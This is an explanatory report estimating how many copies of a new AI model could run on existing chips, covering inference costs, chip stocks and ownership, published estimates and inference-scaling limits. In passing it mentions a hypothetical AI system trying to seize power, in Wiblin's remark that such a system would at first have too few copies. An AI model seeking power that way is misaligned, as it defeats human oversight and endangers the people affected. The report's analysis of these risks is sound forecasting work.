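# How many copies of a newly capable AI model could run on existing chips, and what follows

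## Running an AI model: the work, the chips and who holds them

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. In training, a developer runs trillions of words of text and large sets of practice problems through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. In inference, the developer or a customer uses the finished model to produce output. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster of specialized chips for weeks or months. One running copy of the model needs only a small part of such a cluster, and usually shares that part with other copies. When training ends, the developer can therefore run many copies of the new model on existing chips.

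If a laboratory finished training a much better model tonight, the number of copies it could run next week would depend on how much chip capacity each copy needs and how much capacity the laboratory can get. Factories could add few chips in that time. Writers on AI sometimes use the phrase "compute overhang" for a situation in which the chips to run many copies of a capable model exist before the model does ("compute" is short for computing power). The number of copies matters because employers, governments and safety researchers would have far less time to adjust if AI added the work of a million people within a month than if it did so over ten years.

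### What the chips do when a model runs

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. When a model receives a request, the chips first read the input, which may be a one-line question or a large body of code, and they can process all of its tokens in parallel. They then write the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Reading makes good use of a chip's arithmetic capacity, but writing tends to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, observed this limit when it compared chips from Nvidia and AMD.

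A worked example in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an idea of the gap. The model in the example has 1.6 trillion weights of one byte each, 1.6 terabytes in all, and runs on 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To produce one token, the chips perform one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 3.2 trillion operations. Twenty H100s can do that in about 0.05 milliseconds. But they must also fetch every weight from memory, and at their combined bandwidth of 60 terabytes a second this takes about 27 milliseconds. A single copy running alone would use roughly 0.2 percent of the arithmetic that the chips can do. (The example credits each H100 with 3 quadrillion operations a second. The official figure for 8-bit numbers is closer to 2 quadrillion, which raises the share to 0.3 percent.)

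Operators avoid much of this waste by batching requests. Each time the chips fetch the weights, they use them to compute the next token for many requests. On the figures above, between 300 and 500 requests could share each fetch before the arithmetic took as long as the fetching. Each request would still receive a new token every 27 milliseconds, or about 37 tokens (28 words) a second. A copy is one stream of work by a model, with its own task and text. Several hundred copies can use the same weights in the same chips, so it makes sense to count copies separately from sets of weights.

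Memory also limits batching. For each copy, the chips keep a working memory called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for every token the copy has handled so far. Without it, the chips would have to process the whole text again before each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and copies working on different texts cannot share it. A larger batch lets more copies share each fetch of the weights, but each copy adds its own cache to store and fetch. The example above leaves out the caches. Its twenty H100s have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.6 terabytes together, and the weights alone would fill them. An operator would need more chips, or would have to compress the weights, to run even one copy.

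The problem gets worse when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, because an agent may accumulate a very long text. SemiAnalysis found in its tests of agent work that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, and that operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disk and bring it back efficiently.

Operators must also choose between running more copies and running each one faster. Serving many customers at once gets the most tokens out of each chip, as Tom's Hardware explained in a report on one inference benchmark, but each customer then tends to wait longer for an answer. The number of copies a chip can run therefore depends on how fast each copy must work and how much text it must keep in memory. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes this into account. It replays recorded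 sessions of coding agents on a system and finds the largest number of agents the system can sustain at once, per megawatt of power, while each meets targets for speed and for the delay before its first token.

### A common unit for chips

Several companies design AI chips, which differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip designed for the company's own data centers, can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUs count as 2.3 million H100e.

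The unit measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, which is most often what limits the writing stage of inference. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and Epoch AI counts each of them as one H100e in its sales figures. But an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, against 80 gigabytes and a little over 3 terabytes a second for the H100. That makes the H200 a much better chip for an agent that has to keep a long text in memory.

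Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), combined chip sales with a new index that also counts memory and the links between chips. The links matter because a large model has to be spread over many chips, and Nvidia now sells racks in which 72 chips work closely together. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Multiplying the output of a real H100 by the number of H100e in the world will therefore probably give too low an estimate as newer chips make up more of the stock, at least where the copies work as agents.

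### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that AI chips sold so far totaled more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Fewer were in operation, because data centers need time to install chips after delivery. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of only weeks by the end of that year. This favors the higher figure, although chip designers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company has the hardware.

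These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. For individual chip types, the upper end of most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower end. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and still counts retired chips, but neither should change the total much, since most of the stock is less than two years old.

Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a figure that includes the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since the start of 2024. In 2023 those sales had grown roughly sixfold. The 2.5 figure is the better guide to growth in the near future.

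It also allows a rough estimate for the end of 2026. The totals above imply that about 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5 times a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, would mean sales of about 5, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to roughly 39 million by the end of September. With a lag of one quarter, those chips should all be running by the end of the year.

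Data on buildings point to a similar number. Epoch AI also tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and building permits, and in late November 2026 its list covered 96 sites with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The four sites with the most computing power average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt. If the rest are similar, the 96 sites hold about 16 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the list estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's working AI chips, which would put the world total at about 35 million. Coverage could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 79 percent, which would put the total between 21 and 54 million. Still, both estimates suggest that the working stock had at least doubled since the end of 2025. At this pace, chipmakers add under 2 percent to the stock each week, so a laboratory that finishes a model will have to run it in the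 first week on chips that already exist.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. About 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

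Most companies that develop the leading models are not on the list of owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but those companies also use them to rank posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. The table gives its figures for five American developers.

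| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmest, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this capacity into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix that Nvidia was then selling, divides the power among those chips according to how much each draws in a server, and adds up their H100e. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in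 2025 and the hourly rent of a chip at the time, is 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it rests largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 percent of the total if 16 million H100e were in operation and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

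These shares are a year old and have probably risen. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Part of its new capacity came from a competitor, SpaceXAI. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had built for its own models. Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's computing power, and that their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. They would then have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five.

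### Whose chips, and what kind of jump

The simplest estimate of the number of copies is a division:

copies = chips available ÷ chips needed per copy

The estimate can change more than tenfold depending only on which chips count as available. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it was using roughly 870,000 H100e to serve customers at the end of that year. Suppose, for simplicity, that each copy of a new model needs one H100e. OpenAI could then run 870,000 copies on the chips that already served its customers, or 1.7 million if it also used its research chips. The five developers in the table could together run 6.1 million, and all the world's working chips could run about 16 million. A single laboratory could reach only the first two totals on its own. The other two depend on how fast, and at what price, other owners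 could give up chips that now do other work, and on the developer sharing the model or renting the chips.

The second number in the division depends on the model, and two kinds of sudden progress affect it differently. In a capability jump, a developer produces a model that can do important work its predecessors could not, faster than the chip stock can change. If the new model needs about as much computing power as the old one, the same number of copies can run, but each is more useful. The number may even fall, because developers often get better results by using larger models or by letting a model write out much more reasoning before it answers, both of which take more computing power per task.

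An efficiency jump is a sudden fall in the computing power needed to train or run a model of a given ability. More developers can make such a model when training takes less computing power, and existing chips can run more copies when each copy needs less. If each copy needed a tenth of an H100e instead of a whole one, the chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 could run 8.7 million copies. That is more than half as many as all the working chips in the world could have run at one H100e per copy.

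## The case that millions of copies could run at once

A developer that has just finished training a model still has the chips it used. It can load the weights onto them and start running copies the same day, without buying more chips or making a deal with another company. Those chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and by some estimates many millions.

### Counting copies from a training run

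The chips perform about 2 operations per weight to process one token, as in the earlier example. In training they do this for every token of the training text, then work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. For a model with P weights (also called parameters) and D tokens of training text:

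training cost = 6 × P × D

cost of one output token = 2 × P

If training took T seconds, the chips performed 6 × P × D ÷ T operations a second. Dividing this by the cost of one output token gives the number of tokens they could write each second, which is 3 × D ÷ T. If each copy writes s tokens a second, then:

copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × s)

Training a model on one token takes as much computation as generating three, so a cluster that trained a model on a million tokens a second can generate three million a second with it, whatever the model's size.

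The formula holds only if training and writing use the chips equally well. If the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed in training but only 10 percent in writing, the true count is a quarter of what the formula gives. Writing often uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity, because of the memory limits described earlier. But developers can run a finished model with less precise numbers than they used to train it, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Either would raise the count, as Lukas Finnveden noted in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes practice answers and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Where that stage takes up much of the training, dividing the whole cluster's computing power by what one copy needs gives a safer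 estimate.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had not published the details of the training run, so he estimated that it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He also assumed that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters, so generating each token would take 10¹² operations. The training chips could therefore generate about 3 million tokens a second. He assumed that each copy would generate 10 tokens a second, a deliberately high figure for how much one person thinks, speaks and writes, and arrived at 300,000 copies.

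The formula can be checked against the speed of real chips for Meta's Llama 3 70B, a smaller model released in April 2024. One H100 serving many requests together could write about 2,000 tokens a second with this model. At 40 tokens a second per copy, one chip could run 50 copies, and a Meta training cluster of 24,000 H100s could run 1.2 million. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens and reported that this took 6.4 million chip-hours, or about 11 days on the whole cluster. With those numbers, the formula also gives about 1.2 million copies. So the chips seem to have been about as productive at running the model as at training it, though probably only while each copy handled a fairly short text.

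### Why larger training runs allow more copies

Finnveden showed that a developer can run more copies of a larger model than of a smaller one, if each runs on the cluster that trained it. His argument relies on DeepMind's 2022 finding, from experiments with a model called Chinchilla, that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training computation by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters should then have ten times as much training text. It takes a hundred times as much computing power to train, but only ten times as much to run. To train it in the same time, the developer needs a cluster a hundred times as large, and that cluster can run ten times as many copies.

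By this reasoning, the cluster that trained a model with 100 trillion parameters over one year could write about 200 million tokens a second. For a model ten times as large, it would be 2 billion. Davidson extended his GPT-4 estimate in the same way, assuming that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the last. This gave 3 million copies of a GPT-5 and 30 million of a GPT-6. OpenAI's later models may not have grown like this, so these numbers illustrate the rule and are not estimates for the actual models with those names.

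Many developers also now train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200. A company that expects many customers has good reason to train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Using smaller models further raises the number of copies that could run at once.

The argument depends on models continuing to need enormous amounts of training text. If a developer could train an equally good model of the same size on a tenth of the text, a cluster a tenth as large could train it in the same time, but that cluster could run only a tenth as many copies. A developer that kept its larger cluster could still run as many copies as before, but it would no longer need that many chips to build the model.

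Finnveden also estimated a minimum number of copies. In 2023 he estimated that the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, and he assumed that a quarter of them would be available. If a developer used all of those chips for a year to train one model at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A shorter or smaller training run would produce a smaller model, and the same chips could run more copies of it, so the largest model they could train gives the lowest count.

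This minimum rises with the square root of the computing power available. If the world's working stock of chips at the end of 2026 is about 35 million H100e, it can do about 3.5 × 10²² 16-bit operations a second, nearly nine times Finnveden's figure. The minimum would then roughly triple, to about 70 million tokens a second or 1.4 million copies. This still depends on a quarter of the world's chips being available, which no single developer can count on.

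Tens of millions of tokens a second is far more than the number of people doing AI research, so Finnveden concluded that AI could contribute more to that research than all the human researchers do while each token was still worth much less than a second of an expert's thought. The models would make up the difference by writing out long chains of reasoning, splitting up tasks, and producing many possible solutions and choosing among them. He expected people could supervise such systems fairly easily at first, since no single step would be beyond them.

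A later commenter, who generally supported his post, pointed out that using more computing power to run a model could improve the quality of its answers as well as increase their number. A cluster might then produce the work of a smaller number of good workers rather than many mediocre ones. Finnveden replied that the possibilities he had in mind included one model thinking for a very long time. The commenter also noted that models had become faster since Finnveden wrote the post. Many leading models could write 100 tokens a second, and specialized chips could run a large open model at about 1,000.

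### The published estimates

Other writers have reached much larger numbers than Davidson did, mainly because they assumed later models and larger clusters. The estimates from before 2025 are now useful mainly for showing how people have reasoned about the question, because the chips and models they describe are out of date.

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), estimated that the creator of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the computing power used to train it. He adapted his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power such an AI would need. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

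The result is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the training cluster could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took four months, the cluster must have been three times as large and could run about 900 million. Both of Karnofsky's inputs are uncertain. He assumes a training run more than 30,000 times as large as Davidson's figure for GPT-4, but a copy that needs only ten times as much compute to run as a GPT-4 writing 10 tokens a second. The assumption that training compute would grow far more than the compute needed to run a copy explains nearly all of the difference between 300,000 copies and hundreds of millions.

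Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his estimate on market prices instead. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected that by 2027 there would be fleets equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An hour on one A100 cost about $1, which bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The fleet could therefore write about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which made the fleet equal to roughly 200 million people working day and night. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million people.

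Aschenbrenner's assumption about hardware has held up fairly well. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so a trillion tokens an hour would take about 10 million H100e. OpenAI was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and would pass 10 million in the spring of 2027 if its computing power kept growing fourfold a year. His weaker assumption is that a token from a model able to replace a researcher would cost no more than a token from GPT-4 Turbo. He defended it by noting that GPT-4, a much better model than GPT-3, cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had when it was released. That is one comparison over a few years, and a company might well charge more, or use many more chips, for a model that can do a researcher's job.

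The estimates based on token counts also use different speeds for a copy. The table shows how many copies each estimate would give if every copy wrote 10 tokens a second.

| Estimate | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per copy | Copies | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 training cluster | 3 million | 10 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Finnveden, a quarter of the world's chips in 2023 | 23 million | 50 | 500,000 | 2.3 million |
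| Llama 3 70B on 24,000 H100s | 48 million | 40 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Aschenbrenner, half of a 2027 fleet | 140 million | 1.7 | 100 million | 14 million |

Aschenbrenner's estimate is more than 300 times Davidson's in the fourth column but less than 50 times in the last. The models in the table also differ in ability, and a copy of Llama 3 70B could do much less than the automated researchers Aschenbrenner had in mind.

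Aschenbrenner pointed out that a developer could also run fewer but faster copies. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated that a developer can give up k³ copies of a model to get one that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125, but does only a fifth as much work as they did together. Aschenbrenner used this calculation to suggest that a fleet might run about a million researchers at 100 times human speed. Because the trade reduces the total work done, it makes sense mainly for work that has to be done in sequence.

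Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included a similar number in his definition of "powerful AI", which he first gave in an October 2024 essay and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said this matched the cluster sizes that companies expected by about 2027, but he did not show a calculation. Two million copies would amount to 20 million people at 10 times human speed, and 200 million at 100 times. Amodei's own comparison, a country of 50 million geniuses, falls between the two. He added that waiting for slower things, such as laboratory experiments or other software, might slow the copies' work.

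These estimates all describe the period soon after a model is finished, and the number of copies of that model that could run would then keep growing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiplied three annual trends: chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. The product is about 11 a year, which they rounded down to 10. At that rate, developers could in ten years run 10 billion copies for each one they can run today, more than there are people. They warned that the real number could be much lower, because better models may need much more computing power and research may use a large part of it. Spending is also unlikely to grow 2.5 times a year for another decade. If spending stayed flat, the other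 two trends would still more than quadruple the number of copies each year.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than large language models. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented it at a conference in Munich in October 2010. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from a common prediction of the time that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap, and that human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades. In a blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explained that what happened next would depend on whether hardware or software had been holding AI back.

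If hardware was the obstacle, researchers would build the first human-level AI as soon as they could afford a computer large enough to run it. They would have little computing power left for more copies, and AI could grow only as fast as hardware did. If software was the obstacle, computers would keep improving for years after they were powerful enough. When someone wrote the right program, there would be a "hardware overhang", and a great many copies could run immediately. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would bring slower and more predictable change if it came early than if it came late. Salamon (2011) made a similar point, and added that software, unlike a brain, can run faster whenever faster hardware becomes available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

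AI has since developed in a way that fits neither case well. Leading developers spend as much as they can on chips, as in the first case, but they still end up with enough to run a very large number of copies, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The overhang therefore no longer depends on a long wait for the right software. Shulman and Sandberg did not expect this gap between training and running in 2010. They compared the hardware available with the hardware needed to run an AI, and by that reasoning developers who spend all they can should have little left over to run copies.

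Writers now use "compute overhang" in two main senses. The sense used so far concerns the chips for running copies of a finished model, and this overhang exists whenever training a model takes much more computing power than running it. The other sense comes up in debates about pausing AI development and concerns the chips for the next training run. If governments limited the size of training runs for several years while factories kept making chips, developers could jump ahead to a much larger model as soon as the limit ended. This kind of overhang arises only if something holds training back.

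A commenter on the AI Impacts blog noted that the first sense had become less common. The commenter described the effect as a sudden change in access, where nobody has a certain capability before a training run and anyone who holds the weights can use it on a large scale afterward. The commenter added that the absolute cost of running a model matters more than the gap between that and the training cost. This is true for a customer, who pays for each copy whatever the training cost, but the gap still matters for a developer because it determines how many copies the training cluster can run on the first day.

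### What copies share that human workers do not

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats an AI system's weights as a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. The developer pays for training once and can then use the weights in any number of copies. By contrast, every new surgeon or engineer has to spend years learning what others already know. A developer can therefore afford to spend far more on training one model than any society could spend on educating one person.

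Epoch AI argued that this gives AI an unusual kind of return to scale. With twice as many chips, a developer can run twice as many copies and so do twice as much work. It can also use more chips to train the next model, which should then get more done with the same amount of inference compute. If I is inference compute and T now stands for training compute, the relationship is:

output ∝ I × Tᶜ

The exponent c measures how much inference compute a developer can save by training more. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested a value of around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both training and inference compute would give four times the output. The relationship can hold only over a limited range, because past some point more training no longer makes a model noticeably better at a given task. Prices would also change if AI work became much more plentiful.

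Copies of one model also start with the same skills. A company hiring a million people would have to find, train and manage them, but with AI, as Aschenbrenner put it, the company could teach one system to do the job and then make replicas. If the developer improved the model, it could send the new weights to every copy. The copies could also share their notes and working context, and each should have little trouble understanding what another had written.

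These advantages are smaller if the copies have to specialize. A developer often adapts a model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it a little more on examples of that task. This can make the model worse at other things, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If a million copies were each fine-tuned differently, nobody could simply merge them into one model with all their skills. A model trained only on DNA sequences might also predict them better than a model of the same size that also had to learn programming. The best workforce might then consist of many different models, which could not all use the same update.

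Supporters of the idea have a good reply to part of this. Developers already train models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip processes different examples, and the system combines the results into one set of weights. A large group of copies could do something similar while working, by sending difficult or surprising cases to a central cluster that would keep training the model on them and send back improved weights every few hours. If there were several specialized models, the copies of each could still share updates among themselves. Amodei's definition also allows for groups of copies fine-tuned for different tasks.

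Ordinary training can combine the work of thousands of chips well because they all start from nearly the same weights and exchange results often, but models that have spent weeks learning different jobs are much harder to combine. Central training avoids that problem, but it uses chips that could otherwise run copies, and a developer would want to test each new version before giving it to a million copies.

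Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. People with different backgrounds often notice one another's mistakes, but if one copy tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, the others probably do too. Asking a second copy to check the first will therefore catch fewer errors than asking a different model or a person.

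## The case that the first highly capable models will be too costly to run widely

Estimates of millions of copies assume that each copy of a much better model will need about as much computing power as a copy does today. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that each copy could need far more, and he revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). If developers improve their models mainly by having them use more computation on each task, existing chips will run fewer copies of the new model, and each copy will cost more to run.

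### More computation on each task

Until 2024, most progress came from training larger models on more text. Ord thought this was starting to yield smaller gains. According to press reports, OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which it had trained with about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. In September 2024, the company announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing power on each question. Researchers call this use of extra computing power inference scaling.

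In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets for a job. A model that answers immediately has to write a client's report in one go, but a model given ten or a hundred times as long can draft, criticize and revise it.

If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Ord noted that the developer could instead run as many copies as before, each working 100 times more slowly. The copies Amodei described, which work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then work at human speed at best.

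Each copy would also cost more. Ord gave the example of a system that costs $10,000 an hour to do human-level work because its developer relied on inference scaling, but might have cost $1 an hour if the developer had reached that level through training. In early September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, according to Jeong Seung-pil's *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's older H100 scarce* (2026), so $10,000 would rent about 3,000 of them for an hour. The 870,000 H100e that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 could therefore run fewer than 300 copies at $10,000 an hour, compared with nearly 3 million at $1 an hour.

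### How much inference replaces how much training

The February paper included a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of scaling. It counts in factors of ten, so that a hundredfold increase is 2 and a thousandfold increase is 3:

effective increase = increase in training + 0.7 × increase in inference

By this rule, ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as five times as much training. This is near the middle of the range Ord took from earlier research, 3 to 10 times. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would gain the equivalent of 2.8 factors of ten in training (0.7 × 4), so it would perform almost as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

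The rule also gives an estimate of how many copies a developer would lose by using more inference instead of more training. Matching a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 times as much inference. But the larger training run would also have made each copy take more computation to run, because a model trained with ten times the computation usually has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Dividing 27 by 3.2 gives 8.5, so the developer can run about an eighth as many copies as it could of an equally good model improved through training. In the interview, Ord rounded this to a tenth. He supposed that a model with very large effects on the world would need 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation, or four tenfold increases, which is how he got from $1 an hour to $10,000. Without the rounding, the figure would be about $5,000.

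Ord warned against relying too much on the formula. The gains from inference often level off after a few factors of ten, and developers then need new research to go further. A model tends to become incoherent when its reasoning gets much longer, unless the developer trains it to stay coherent. Extra inference helps most with tasks that have many steps or answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. But these limits have moved quickly. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

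A developer can also choose how much inference compute to use for each task, which it cannot do with training compute. It might use 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard proof and nothing extra on a routine email. The same chips could then run a few copies that use a lot of compute on the hardest problems and many copies that use little on everything else.

### Why a high price might buy time

If the first human-level systems cost much less than human workers, a developer could immediately put them to work at a large profit, spend the profit on chips and run more copies. A system that cost more than the people it could replace would not start this cycle. Ord thought there might be a period in which safety researchers could study such systems and world leaders could see what they do, before many companies could afford them. He suggested that at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration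 before the United Nations General Assembly would be worth the $6 million.

The price would then fall in steps. Customers who would not pay $10,000 an hour might pay $2,000, and others might wait for $100, so the system would spread over several years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, pointed out that if costs fell tenfold each year, researchers paying $10,000 an hour would be studying a system that would cost $10 an hour three years later. He also thought that a system trying to seize power would at first have too few copies to do it.

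All of this depends on the developer telling others what it has. A company could use a million times the usual inference compute for its own work, and Ord noted that most existing rules cover only released models. He wanted governments to require developers to disclose what their best internal systems can do. Without such a rule, a high price might only mean that the company and its richest customers have the system years before anyone else.

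### Long tasks need more memory

The copies' KV caches set a second limit on how many can run. In response to the estimate that Meta's training cluster could run 1.2 million copies of Llama 3 70B, one critic objected that the caches could fill the chips' memory long before the copies used up the chips' arithmetic capacity. The critic's example was a model with 100 trillion weights, where each copy needed a cache 1 percent as large as the weights. At one byte per weight, each cache would take up a terabyte, and a million copies would need more than 12 million H100s to store the caches alone.

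Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides data for an example with a real model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. One of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so storing one copy of the weights leaves 12.9 terabytes for caches.

| Text each copy keeps in memory | Cache per copy | Copies that fit in one rack |
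|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 |
| 256,000 tokens (the model's limit) | 9 GB | 1,400 |

With the shorter text, the rack needs at most half a millisecond of arithmetic to write 1,000 tokens for one copy. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second takes 29 seconds to write that many, so the rack can do the arithmetic for at least 57,000 copies, but it only has enough memory for 46,000.

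The rack could not run that many copies at a useful speed, because fetching all their caches would take too long. Epoch AI found that real systems reach only about 30 percent of the chips' peak memory bandwidth. At that rate, a rack with full memory would write about 13 tokens a second for each copy. It could run only about 1,000 copies, or 14 per chip, at 35 tokens a second each with 128,000 tokens of text per copy. Operators can improve on this by having a small model draft several tokens at a time, which the large model then checks in a single fetch. But Kimi K2.6 already compresses its cache, and a model that didn't would need more memory.

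Deleting caches does not solve the problem, because the chips must process the text again when the copy resumes work, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce about a fortieth as much output when every request brings 128,000 tokens of new text instead of 8,000. A copy that works on one task for days will therefore need a lot of either memory or arithmetic.

### Was computing power scarce in 2026?

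If chips are already fully occupied, a new model's copies will have to displace other work. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about 10-fold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

The demand figure is the less reliable one. It comes from the number of tokens Google processes and from an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of these tokens came from large models rather than small, cheap ones, and price changes also affected how much people used. Still, some customers used very large amounts. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each.

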